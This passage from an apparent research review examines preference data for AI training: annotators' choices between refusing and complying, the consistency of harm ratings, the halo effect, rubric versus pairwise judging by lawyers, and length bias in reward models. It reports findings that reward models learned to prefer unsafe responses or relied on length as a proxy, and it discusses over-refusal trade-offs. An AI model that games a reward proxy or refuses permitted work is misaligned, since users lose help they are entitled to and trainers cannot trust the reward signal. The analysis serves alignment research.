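This analysis depends entirely on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. Buyl and colleagues had it judge each pair in both orders and excluded the cases where its verdict changed with the order (0.7% in HH-RLHF and 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF). This addresses one known bias of language models, but the remaining verdicts could still be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that even deciding whether a response rejects cruelty takes discretion.

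They also asked GPT-4o and two other language models which response was better overall. The table shows how often each judge went against a consensus of the principles.

| Judge | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, main label | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Human annotators, helpfulness label | none | 20.0% |
| Human annotators, safety label | none | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
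| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o almost never went against the consensus of its own judgments, while the other two models went against it 7% to 16% of the time. The consensus is therefore partly specific to GPT-4o, and some of the 28.9% for human annotators probably reflects disagreement with GPT-4o rather than arbitrary choice. The comparison is also a little unfair to the humans. The models could mark a pair as having no clearly better response, and the figures exclude those pairs, but HH-RLHF records a winner for every pair, however close.

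Some of the 28.9% is probably error. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited the HH-RLHF dataset and found conceptual failures and quality problems.

### Refusals across datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did not start from a list of principles. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that summarises complicated data with a few active features at a time, to discover how the responses in a dataset differ. Their method has five steps:

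1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract B's embedding from A's.
2. Train the autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four of them active in a typical pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
3. Show a language model five pairs with high values on a feature and have it describe the difference in words.
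4. Have another language model apply that description to 300 other pairs. Drop the feature if the answers don't correlate with its values.
5. Predict the annotators' choices from each remaining feature, using a logistic regression that also includes the difference in word count.

The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate. A figure of −31 for refusing means A's win rate is 31 points lower when A refuses than when B does, with length held constant. Because the researchers randomised which response was A, we can convert this into a win rate of about 35% for the refusing response. Adjusting for length matters because refusals tend to be short.

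They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In four of them, a feature came close to a direct contest between complying and refusing:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature | Approximate win rate of the refusing response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% | 35% |
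| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 | 15% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% | 57% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% | 67% |

The labels in Tulu 3, a training mixture from the Allen Institute for AI, come mainly from a language model, so only the other three rows are about human annotators. Among those, the refusing response wins about a third of the time in one dataset and two-thirds in another.

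The Arena figure covers all refusals, including refusals of harmless requests. Hosking's crowdworkers also marked refusals down more than any other fault, so we should expect a large effect. But when Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values, they found that most contained a justified refusal and an unsafe response, and that voters had overwhelmingly chosen the unsafe one. Responses that avoided sexual content also did 14 points worse, and this effect persisted after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

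Other Arena features make it less clear that voters like unsafe content. Cautious, noncommittal framing lowered the win rate by 21 points, which suggests that voters dislike evasion in general. A separate feature for producing explicit content instead of refusing had no clear effect (+1 point), which seems inconsistent with the 14-point penalty for avoiding such content. Movva and colleagues warn that a short description cannot capture everything a feature responds to. They also estimated each effect separately, so the effects of overlapping features may partly reflect the same votes.

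Annotators in HH-RLHF disliked evasion too. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question counted against a response by 14 points, as much as engaging with a violent or illegal request did. They seem to have wanted a direct answer unless the request was harmful. The features also explain this dataset least well. They achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

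One check on the method used Community Alignment, where some annotators wrote down why they preferred a response. In 60% of cases, at least one feature active in the response pair matched the written reason, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

### What the overall verdict in PKU-SafeRLHF favours

PKU-SafeRLHF seems well suited to measuring this trade-off, because its annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately and the dataset also includes an overall preference. Buyl and colleagues used each kind of label to rank the 21 principles, then compared the rankings using a measure called discretion discrepancy. This is roughly the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite orders, so it is 0% for identical rankings and 100% for reversed ones.

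The overall ranking ordered about 54 of the 210 pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking (a discrepancy of 25.6%) and about 67 differently from the safety ranking (32.1%). Buyl and colleagues conclude that the overall preference put helpfulness first.

The evidence for that is weak. The standard errors are 4.3 and 3.9 points, so if the two estimates were independent, the difference of 6.5 points would be only about 1.1 times its standard error. The measure also weights all reversals equally, so swapping "support democracy" with "value individual liberty" adds as much to the discrepancy as swapping "be helpful" with "avoid harm".

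Other results suggest that safety wins. The overall preference went against a consensus of principles about as often as the safety label did (14.4% and 14.0%), whereas the helpfulness label did so more often (20.0%). Movva and colleagues, who also analysed the overall preference, found that a response that fulfilled a harmful request beat a refusal only about a third of the time. Giving actionable advice on how to commit or conceal wrongdoing lowered the win rate by 30 points. Being very brief also lowered it, by as much as 28 points. Annotators may have wanted a full and useful answer as long as it was safe. If so, the overall ranking would resemble the helpfulness ranking on most principles even if safety usually won the direct conflicts.

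### Why the datasets disagree

Arena voters and the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators had different tasks, so the difference in their results doesn't show that Arena voters care less about harm. Arena gives its voters no safety guidelines, while the PKU project had annotators check each response against 19 categories of harm. For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked its crowdworkers explicitly about harmfulness. If the HH-RLHF figure pools that part with the helpfulness part, as it appears to, the effect among people who were asked about harm may be larger than 14 points.

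The prompts also differ. Anthropic's crowdworkers typed harmful requests to provoke bad behaviour, so they lost nothing if the model refused. An Arena user who asks for erotic fiction probably wants to read it, so a refusal immediately denies them something they want, whereas any harm from compliance usually falls on somebody else or is hard to identify. The same person could reasonably vote for refusal as a crowdworker and compliance as an Arena user.

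The preferences annotators can express also depend on the responses they see. Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences (the features on which the two responses differ) from expressed preferences (the features that predict which response the annotator chooses). If both responses refuse, the choice doesn't show how the annotator feels about refusals.

PRISM and Community Alignment used the same wording to ask annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and often differed in whether they engaged with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed mainly in content. PRISM can therefore show that annotators dislike a model that won't express an opinion on controversial topics (−14 points), while Community Alignment provides much less evidence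 on that question.

How much the two responses differ also matters. In the résumé example from HH-RLHF, neither response invents any work experience. The choice is between a pointed question and a vague offer of help, a much milder conflict than one between a refusal and a complete answer. A 14-point effect on mild conflicts could reflect more concern about harm than a 34-point effect on stark ones.

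Even a large effect may have little to do with the value it seems to measure. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. Someone who asks for a stylish outfit for a formal event may not want a paragraph about renting clothes to protect the environment. An analyst who looked only at the coefficient might conclude that these annotators were hostile to environmentalism.

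Developers often train one model on a mix of datasets, which may reward compliance with a harmful request in some pairs and penalise it in others. Preference data can also work against earlier safety training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tracked the open model Olmo 3 through its training and found that two stages made it safer, but a later stage using preference pairs made it less safe.

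### Reversing the votes

Movva and colleagues tried to repair the Arena data by taking up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapping the winner and loser so that the refusal won. They then trained a small reward model on the altered votes and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

Reversing 1,000 of the votes raised accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The reward model trained on the original votes had therefore learned to prefer unsafe responses. The one trained after the reversal preferred safe responses more often than chance, but was still wrong more than half the time. Performance on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The votes came from two releases that together contained about 240,000 before filtering, so a very small share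 of the labels accounted for much of the problem.

The same 1,000 changes also rearranged the arena's ranking. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Rating shifts this large from so few votes suggest that refusals were concentrated in certain models.

The reversed votes were errors only if the voters were supposed to apply a developer's safety policy rather than report their own preferences. The researchers also chose the pairs by the strength of a feature, not by judging each request. One refused prompt asked for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. That is tasteless, but a refusal is not obviously the better response. The case for refusing is much stronger for another prompt, which asked for a script that dwelt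 on an underage character's bodily functions.

### Labels made without a safety score

A dataset's scoring criteria can affect the trade-off between helpfulness and avoiding harm before anyone compares two responses. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, has GPT-4 scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but none for safety. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how UltraFeedback's popular "binarized" version turns these scores into single preferences by labelling the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

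*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tested what these labels favour by having three scorers rejudge 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. The third scorer, a part of ArmoRM that scores only safety, agreed 45.2% of the time, which is below chance (p = 0.033). The paper takes this as a sign that the labels reflect a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety, though users of the dataset might take them for a neutral measure of quality.

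The contrast between the scorers is large, but the safety scorer's 45.2% agreement with the labels is harder to interpret. A scorer unrelated to the labels would agree on half the pairs, so the evidence that the labels actively favour less safe responses is the shortfall of about five points. The 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 41% to just under 50%.

That shortfall could come from a strong conflict in a few pairs. If a fifth of the pairs had a real difference in safety, and the scorer agreed with half of the labels on the rest, its agreement on that fifth would have to be as low as 26%. The shortfall could also come from a weak tendency across all the pairs. For example, the safety scorer might score shorter responses slightly higher, even for harmless questions, while GPT-4 gave higher scores to fuller ones. Testing pairs where one response was clearly unsafe could help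 distinguish these explanations.

### Are harm judgments stable enough to have weights?

To give harm avoidance a weight, researchers have to assume that annotators have fairly stable views about what is harmful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often don't. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people give answers, called non-attitudes, to questions on which they have no opinion, and that they construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

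One of their examples of a constructed preference, from PRISM, involves both helpfulness and caution. An annotator twice rated the same noncommittal answer to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 out of 100 one time and 54 the other. The answer could seem suitably balanced or unhelpfully evasive. If the annotator's rating depends on which description occurs to them first, no single weight on caution can represent their preference.

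For judgments of harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. It includes three pairs of prompts that, in the researchers' view, make the same kind of request in different words. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and one rated the first wording 100 and the second 0. For two innocuous questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5% gave ratings that far apart. Most people were reasonably consistent, but they were less consistent on the requests where a safety judgment matters.

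Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each annotator an inconsistency score. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much an annotator's ratings varied within each theme. They divided this by the variation among an equal number of that annotator's ratings, drawn at random. A score near 1 means that ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings of unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers report that removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

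That figure may be too high because it seems to combine two comparisons. The detailed results come from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everybody, panels of only consistent annotators gave a different majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (about 11%), and panels of only inconsistent annotators did so on 11. Together, 17 and 11 come to 18.7% of the prompts. Some of the 17 differences could also be due to chance, since small panels will disagree about borderline prompts regardless of who is on them. A comparison with randomly chosen halves of the annotators would show how many.

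A more basic problem with the inconsistency score is that prompts on the same theme are not equally harmful. Of two prompts about children tormenting a cat, one asks for far more graphic detail. An annotator who rates them 40 and 90 will tend to look less consistent than one who rates both 95, though the first has drawn a sensible distinction. Ratings close to 100 also have little room to vary. The correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating could therefore come partly from the way the score works, so it is weak evidence that lenient annotators are careless.

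### Inconsistency or disagreement?

Much of the variation in harm judgments can reasonably be treated as legitimate disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, ratings depended on both the prompt and the annotator. Predictions tailored to individual annotators were more accurate than predictions based on the consensus, which would not happen if their answers were purely random. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024), in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, point out that annotators' social and personal backgrounds influence their safety labels, and that these labels cannot be checked against a clear correct answer about what a model should do.

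If so, removing the more lenient half of the annotators not only cleans the data but also adopts the stricter half's standard. A model trained on the result might refuse more often, even though no one decided that it should. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that genuine differences in values belong in the data, and say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

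Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person can also occur together. An annotator who rates the reactor request 30 under both wordings holds an unusual view that a survey of values should record, while one who rates it 100 and then 0 has not given a usable answer about how harmful it is. A researcher with one rating per person cannot tell these two annotators apart. Collecting repeated judgments could distinguish them, and the most useful items to repeat would be pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer. PluriHarms has no such pairs because its annotators rated prompts, so they never had to trade helpfulness against avoiding harm.

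## Can annotators report their criteria separately?

Regressions only roughly recover the reasons behind a single preference. Developers could instead ask annotators to explain each choice or to judge each criterion separately. Both methods assume that people know what influenced them. The second also assumes that they can judge each criterion independently of the others.

### Do people know why they chose?

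Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People sometimes fail to notice something that strongly affected a judgment, or notice it without realising it had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgments using an implicit theory of what would cause them. An annotator who picked an answer because of its bold headings may sincerely say that it was more accurate, because accuracy seems a likelier reason for preferring an answer.

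An annotator's theory about why they preferred a response can also be right. If an annotator rejects a legal answer and says it cites a case that doesn't exist, that is probably the real reason. Stated reasons are least trustworthy when the choice was influenced by something people don't expect to matter, such as layout or the order of the responses.

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but they knew of no empirical research programme that continued its work.

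Policy-capturing studies test a narrower kind of self-knowledge, whether people can state their own weights. In the salary study described earlier, stated weights predicted new decisions less well than regression weights did, and the job-choice study gave mixed results. People may still know their priorities, though. Someone may know that accuracy matters most to them but not whether it deserves 40 or 60 points out of 100.

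*Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* describes a design that would suit annotators. Participants choose between options whose attributes the researchers have varied, then report how much weight they think they gave each attribute and whether they used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fit models to the choices and compare the results with each person's report. If annotators chose between AI responses edited to vary on each criterion, the same comparison could show which criteria they misreport.

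### What annotators write down

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a large set of written reasons for preferences between AI responses, which NVIDIA released that year. Three to five annotators usually judged each pair of responses. They rated both on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one and explained why in a free-text box. The explanations averaged about 100 words.

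The guidelines ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. When these conflicted, annotators were to favour the higher-ranked one. They could call a response "slightly better" only if the two responses did not differ in correctness or in following instructions. If everything else was equal, they were to prefer the shorter response.

Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of 6,618 justifications, one per pair, discussed a given factor, and then grouped the factors. About 90.1% of justifications mentioned at least one factor close to the five rated attributes, which Wang and colleagues regard as the substance of a response. Only 5.9% mentioned a stylistic factor, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or a match with the user's writing style. The table shows some of the individual factors.

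| Factor discussed | Share of justifications | Group |
|---|---|---|
| How informative | 63.7% | Substance |
| How well written | 38.0% | Substance |
| How relevant | 36.7% | Substance |
| How concise or focused | 19.7% | Substance |
| How truthful | 16.0% | Substance |
| How well structured | 13.5% | Substance |
| How engaging | 2.7% | Style |
| How friendly | 1.4% | Style |

"Substance" here includes good writing, concision and structure, most of which would count as style elsewhere. "Style" covers only tone, such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness. The figures therefore don't show that annotators ignored length and formatting. In a separate question, the language model found that 23.6% of justifications discussed verbosity, but it didn't identify whether the annotator wanted more detail or less.

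Wang and colleagues take the rarity of stylistic reasons as a sign that their guidance worked. They may well be right, since annotators with a ranked list of priorities have less room to reward style. But annotators could also see from the list which reasons the client would accept, so they may have left style out of their explanations. Suppose tone decided a quarter of the preferences, and annotators admitted this in a quarter of those cases. About 6% of the justifications would then mention tone, close to the observed figure. Annotators had also just rated the responses on five attributes, so they could reuse those terms in their explanations.

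A regression on annotators' choices would help decide between these readings. If annotators followed the guidance, a friendlier or more persuasive response should have little advantage once correctness and the other listed criteria are held constant. If it still won more often, the annotators were leaving something out when they reported their criteria.

Movva's team found that annotators' written reasons in Community Alignment contain some information about their choices. But when an annotator mentions truthfulness, a reader can't tell how much it affected the choice, or whether it did at all. In the NVIDIA project, a reward model trained to write the justification before naming the winner scored slightly lower on a benchmark than one trained to name only the winner (88.1% against 90.0%).

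### Correcting a machine's account

People might find it easier to recognise a wrong account of their preferences than to write a correct one. *From Weights to Words* tested this in two experiments, neither of which involved AI responses. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films to watch.

A language model first proposed ten dimensions for each subject, such as tradition for the dilemmas and humour for the films. Each participant then made 20 choices. In two of the three conditions, participants saw three tentative inferences after every choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could affirm or remove each inference, and the other could move it along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

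The researchers fitted two sets of weights to each participant's choices. One used only the choices, and the other also used the corrections, by penalising weights that differed from the profile the participant had endorsed. The researchers compared how well the two sets predicted choices left out of the fitting. Participants also rated which of the two resulting profiles described them better, on a six-point scale where positive scores favour the profile with corrections.

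| Experiment and form of correction | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Preference for the corrected profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Corrections improved the predictions in three of the four cases. In the fourth, participants clearly preferred the corrected profile even though it didn't predict their choices any better. The fact that a person agrees with an account of their preferences is therefore poor evidence that the account is accurate.

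The corrections helped most when the model had data on only a few choices, and helped less as the number of choices grew. For the dilemmas, the best predictions came from a weaker penalty than the researchers had used during the live experiment, so the corrections should have had less influence than the researchers first gave them.

The gains may not come from self-knowledge alone. Someone who has just affirmed that they value tradition may choose the traditional option next time to stay consistent, in which case the corrections would predict later choices partly by changing them. Researchers could rule this out by collecting the corrections after all the choices, or by testing the predictions on choices that participants made before they saw any inferences.

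### The halo effect

Annotators who judge each criterion separately don't need a theory about why they chose a response. They only have to say which response is more accurate, which is clearer, and so on. The main danger is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the separate judgments.

Suppose an annotator compares 100 pairs of equally accurate responses and chooses entirely on style. The annotator also rates accuracy, marking the preferred response as more accurate in 30 pairs and marking a tie in the other 70. In all 30 pairs without a tie, the accuracy rating matches the overall choice. An analyst could conclude that accuracy perfectly predicts this annotator's preferences, even though it had no influence on them.

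Honest ratings of two criteria can be strongly correlated without a halo, because careful writers may produce text that is both accurate and clear. Researchers can look for a halo by changing how well a text meets one criterion and checking whether ratings of another change. If a planted factual error lowers the rating for layout, the annotator's overall impression has probably influenced that rating. When Hosking's team paired responses with the wrong prompts, crowdworkers reported more factual errors, even though the responses had not changed.

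A second test gives each criterion to a different person. Suppose accuracy and clarity judgments correlate at 0.6 when one annotator makes both, but at 0.3 when two annotators make one each. The criteria are evidently somewhat related, but the extra correlation comes from something within the annotator. A halo effect is the obvious candidate, though a genuine but unusual view of that pair of responses might also affect both of an annotator's judgments. Random carelessness wouldn't explain the difference, since it lowers both correlations.

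Researchers can also ask the overall question before or after the criteria, though either order can affect the answers. An annotator who chooses first may rate the criteria to fit that choice, while one who sees the criteria first may base the overall choice on those listed.

### When five criteria predict the choice

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) played listeners a line spoken in English and two Japanese versions of it, mostly produced by speech-synthesis systems. The listeners chose the better version overall, with no ties allowed, and then compared the two on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. Three listeners judged most pairs.

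Huo and colleagues predicted the majority's overall choice from listeners' votes on five criteria. They scored each pair on each criterion by subtracting the votes for B from the votes for A and dividing by the number of listeners. If two listeners preferred A's timing and the third called it a tie, the pair scored 2/3 for timing. They added the five scores with equal weights and used a logistic regression to convert the total into a probability. This method predicted the overall choice correctly in 93.0% of 302 Japanese comparisons and 82.6% of 293 Spanish ones, where listeners agreed with each other less. A more flexible model, which could weight the criteria differently, did no better on the Japanese set (92.1%).

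Huo and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the criteria caused the choice. Listeners named the winner first, so they could have marked the criteria to justify that choice. The success of equal weights also doesn't show that listeners weighed the criteria equally, because many sets of weights can predict the choices about equally well.

The listeners divided two to one in 122 of the 302 Japanese comparisons. The equal-weight total was wrong in about 21 of the 302, so even if every mistake fell among the split votes, it was right in about 83% of them. A new panel might easily have reached a different majority on many of those pairs. The criterion votes therefore seem to reflect the impressions of the particular people who cast them. Listeners may have accurately reported what they noticed, or their overall verdicts may have influenced their criterion votes. Criterion votes from a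 second panel would help to tell which.

There is some evidence against a total halo effect. Listeners chose a tie in 55% of the criterion judgments, so they can't simply have copied the overall winner onto every criterion.

### One pair, five verdicts

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) applied a similar procedure to text. Their annotators compared 2,205 pairs of AI responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, and then on overall quality. For each question, they chose A, B, a tie or "I am not sure" and explained the answer in two or three sentences. The guidelines told them to evaluate each criterion independently and to check facts in reliable sources. Each pair took 12 minutes on average.

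In one pair, a user asks what the actor Chris Tucker's first film was. Response A correctly names *House Party 3*. Response B names *Friday*, then contradicts itself by naming *Panther*. The annotator preferred A for truthfulness and overall, and marked the other three criteria as ties. A single preference would have recorded only that A won, but with the separate verdicts we can infer that truthfulness was probably the reason.

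Most pairs contain little information about trade-offs. Annotators marked ties in 94.6% of safety judgments and 72.4% of truthfulness judgments, but in only 13.8% of overall judgments. Only 225 pairs (10.2%) were conflict pairs, in which annotators preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another. The study's design accounts for some of the shortage of conflicts, because annotators had to reject any pair with a refusal or a claim that would take more than 15 minutes to check. A halo effect could also have concealed some conflicts by making the response that annotators preferred overall seem at least as good on every criterion.

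The separate labels also depended heavily on who made them. Annotators called naturalness a tie in 95.1% of the French pairs but only 12.8% of the Spanish ones, although both sets came from the same five models and largely the same translated prompts. A gap this large suggests that the French and Spanish annotators had different standards for what counts as a noticeable difference, though the models may differ more in Spanish. Only one annotator labelled each pair before a colleague reviewed it, so there is no measure of agreement to check this against.

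Mikhailov and colleagues also had twelve language models judge the pairs. Asking about each criterion in a separate request hardly changed agreement with the annotators when the models gave only verdicts. When the models also had to give reasons, separate requests lowered a standard agreement score by 3.0 points. The lower score doesn't necessarily count against separating the criteria, because the annotators had answered all five questions on one page. If their verdicts influenced one another, a model that saw the questions together might match them better.

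The models' reasons did not indicate whether a verdict was right, because they clearly supported even the wrong verdicts. People read a sample of the reasons without seeing the responses. When the model's verdict was wrong, they inferred that verdict from 87% of its reasons and the annotator's verdict from only 2%.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared single preferences with scoring by rubric, a list of specific criteria with points attached. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and used 30 realistic legal tasks, such as summarising a court order or redrafting a clause in a client's favour.

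This kind of work has no answer key, so Yang and colleagues created quality differences by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at an excellent, good or intermediate level. The level applied to six qualities at once, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and judged the differences realistic.

On each task, a lawyer either compared the three documents in pairs or scored each one with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The rubrics gave points for elements of structure, style and substance, and deducted points for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

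| Measure | Single preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Intended better document won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

To compute the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on each task, used them to rank the three levels, and compared this ranking with the intended one. They then averaged the correlations across tasks. With only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, so a mean of 0.908 suggests that the pooled preferences put the levels in the intended order for most tasks.

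The contrast looks smaller in individual judgments because pooling magnifies it. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, their majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time. Single preferences clearly do better on both measures, and the 95% interval for the difference in individual judgments is 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points.

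The rubric items seem to have detected few of the differences that the instructions created. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single item, documents of different levels received the same points. The rubrics' failure was not due to every document scoring near the maximum. The penalties were not the cause either, since removing them made little difference to the lawyers' results. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric written for depth and nuance might have done better.

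The experiment also changed two things at once. The lawyers with rubrics had to split quality into parts and score one document at a time, and either change could explain the weaker result. The NVIDIA data suggest that scoring one response at a time loses detail by itself. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A better test of separate criteria would have lawyers compare two documents on each criterion, as the annotators for *PRIMEAPE* did.

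### Reversing the lengths

In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the document intended to be better was also longer. The excellent version was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one. A program that always chose the longer document would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, so agreement with that order is not strong evidence of legal judgment.

Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent document stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the rewritten one would have about 3,000. The table shows how often the excellent document won.

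| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent document longer | Excellent document shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Once the weaker document was longer, the lawyers preferred it slightly more often than not. Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length by assuming that it helped the excellent document in the first round exactly as much as it hurt in the second:

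first win rate = 50% + Q + L

second win rate = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is everything else. Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With equal lengths, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time. The 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the lawyers probably responded to something besides length, though perhaps only slightly.

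The estimated effect of length is about as large as the 12.7-point lead of single preferences over rubrics. Subtracting one from the other would be wrong, because the follow-up did not include rubric scores. Longer documents may also score higher on rubrics, so reversing the lengths could have lowered the rubrics' result too.

L is also not necessarily a bias. To fill 3,000 words, Claude may have added analysis that a lawyer would reasonably value, in which case the weaker document was no longer clearly weaker. If it added padding instead, the rewritten document became worse in other respects, and the calculation understates the effect of length. In the original comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the better document did not grow steadily with the gap in word count. It was 64.0% for the smallest quarter of gaps and 65.7% for the largest. The lawyers may have noticed which document was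 longer without caring much about the size of the difference.

### Choosing a format

A single preference works better when a developer mainly needs a ranking and nobody can list in advance what makes a response good. It is quick, and people can register small differences that a five-point scale or a checklist would miss. The lawyers' results are a reason to control length before collecting votes, by matching the responses' lengths or by making each version the longer one equally often.

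Separate judgments are worth the extra time when the developer needs to know what is wrong with a response, or intends to weight the criteria differently than the annotators would. Comparing two responses on each criterion, with ties allowed, seems safer than scoring each response alone, although no experiment described here tests that choice on its own. For at least some pairs, different people should judge different criteria, so that the developer can measure the halo effect.

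Many projects will want both an overall verdict and separate judgments on each criterion. Asking for the verdict first keeps the list of criteria from influencing it, but annotators may choose better if they check for errors first, as Hosking's checklist experiment suggests. Developers can measure the effect of the order by randomising it. Written reasons are most useful for finding criteria missing from the list, and developers can then use a regression or an edited response to test whether those criteria affect the choice.

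## Does a reward model learn the annotators' weights?

Annotators' weights can change twice, first when developers train a reward model on the annotators' choices and again when they train an AI assistant to score highly on that model. The reward model's training data shows only which response the annotator chose, so the model may learn to reward the wrong feature. Even if the reward model learns the annotators' weights exactly, the assistant's training will change it most in whatever ways are easiest to change.

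### Credit for the wrong feature

Suppose an annotator chooses a response because it is more accurate, and it is also longer. A reward model can fit this choice by giving higher scores to accurate responses or to long ones. Length is easier to detect than accuracy, which takes knowledge of the subject to recognise, so relying on length often reduces the training loss sooner. Training can correct this reliance on length only with pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter.

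Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found signs of this in early reward models. They used three datasets, labelled by human comparisons of answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) and machine-generated preferences (RLCD). They measured how strongly reward correlated with length among eight responses to the same prompt. They then removed training pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, and trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

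| Dataset | Longer response won | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% | −0.13 | 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% | −0.09 | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.62 | 73.1% |

The labels favored longer responses only slightly, while the rewards correlated strongly with length, but that alone doesn't prove that the reward model gave length too much weight. If annotators chose the longer response 56% of the time and nothing else about their choices were predictable, the best-fitting reward model would score the longer response 0.24 higher in every pair. That weight would be correct, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts a lead of 0.24 into a 56% chance of being chosen.

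The reward models' mistakes are better evidence. When a model confidently favoured the losing response, that response was usually the longer one, and a lead of 0.24 is too small to make a model confident. Balancing the WebGPT data removed the correlation but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, so it had apparently learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation.

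### What edited responses reveal

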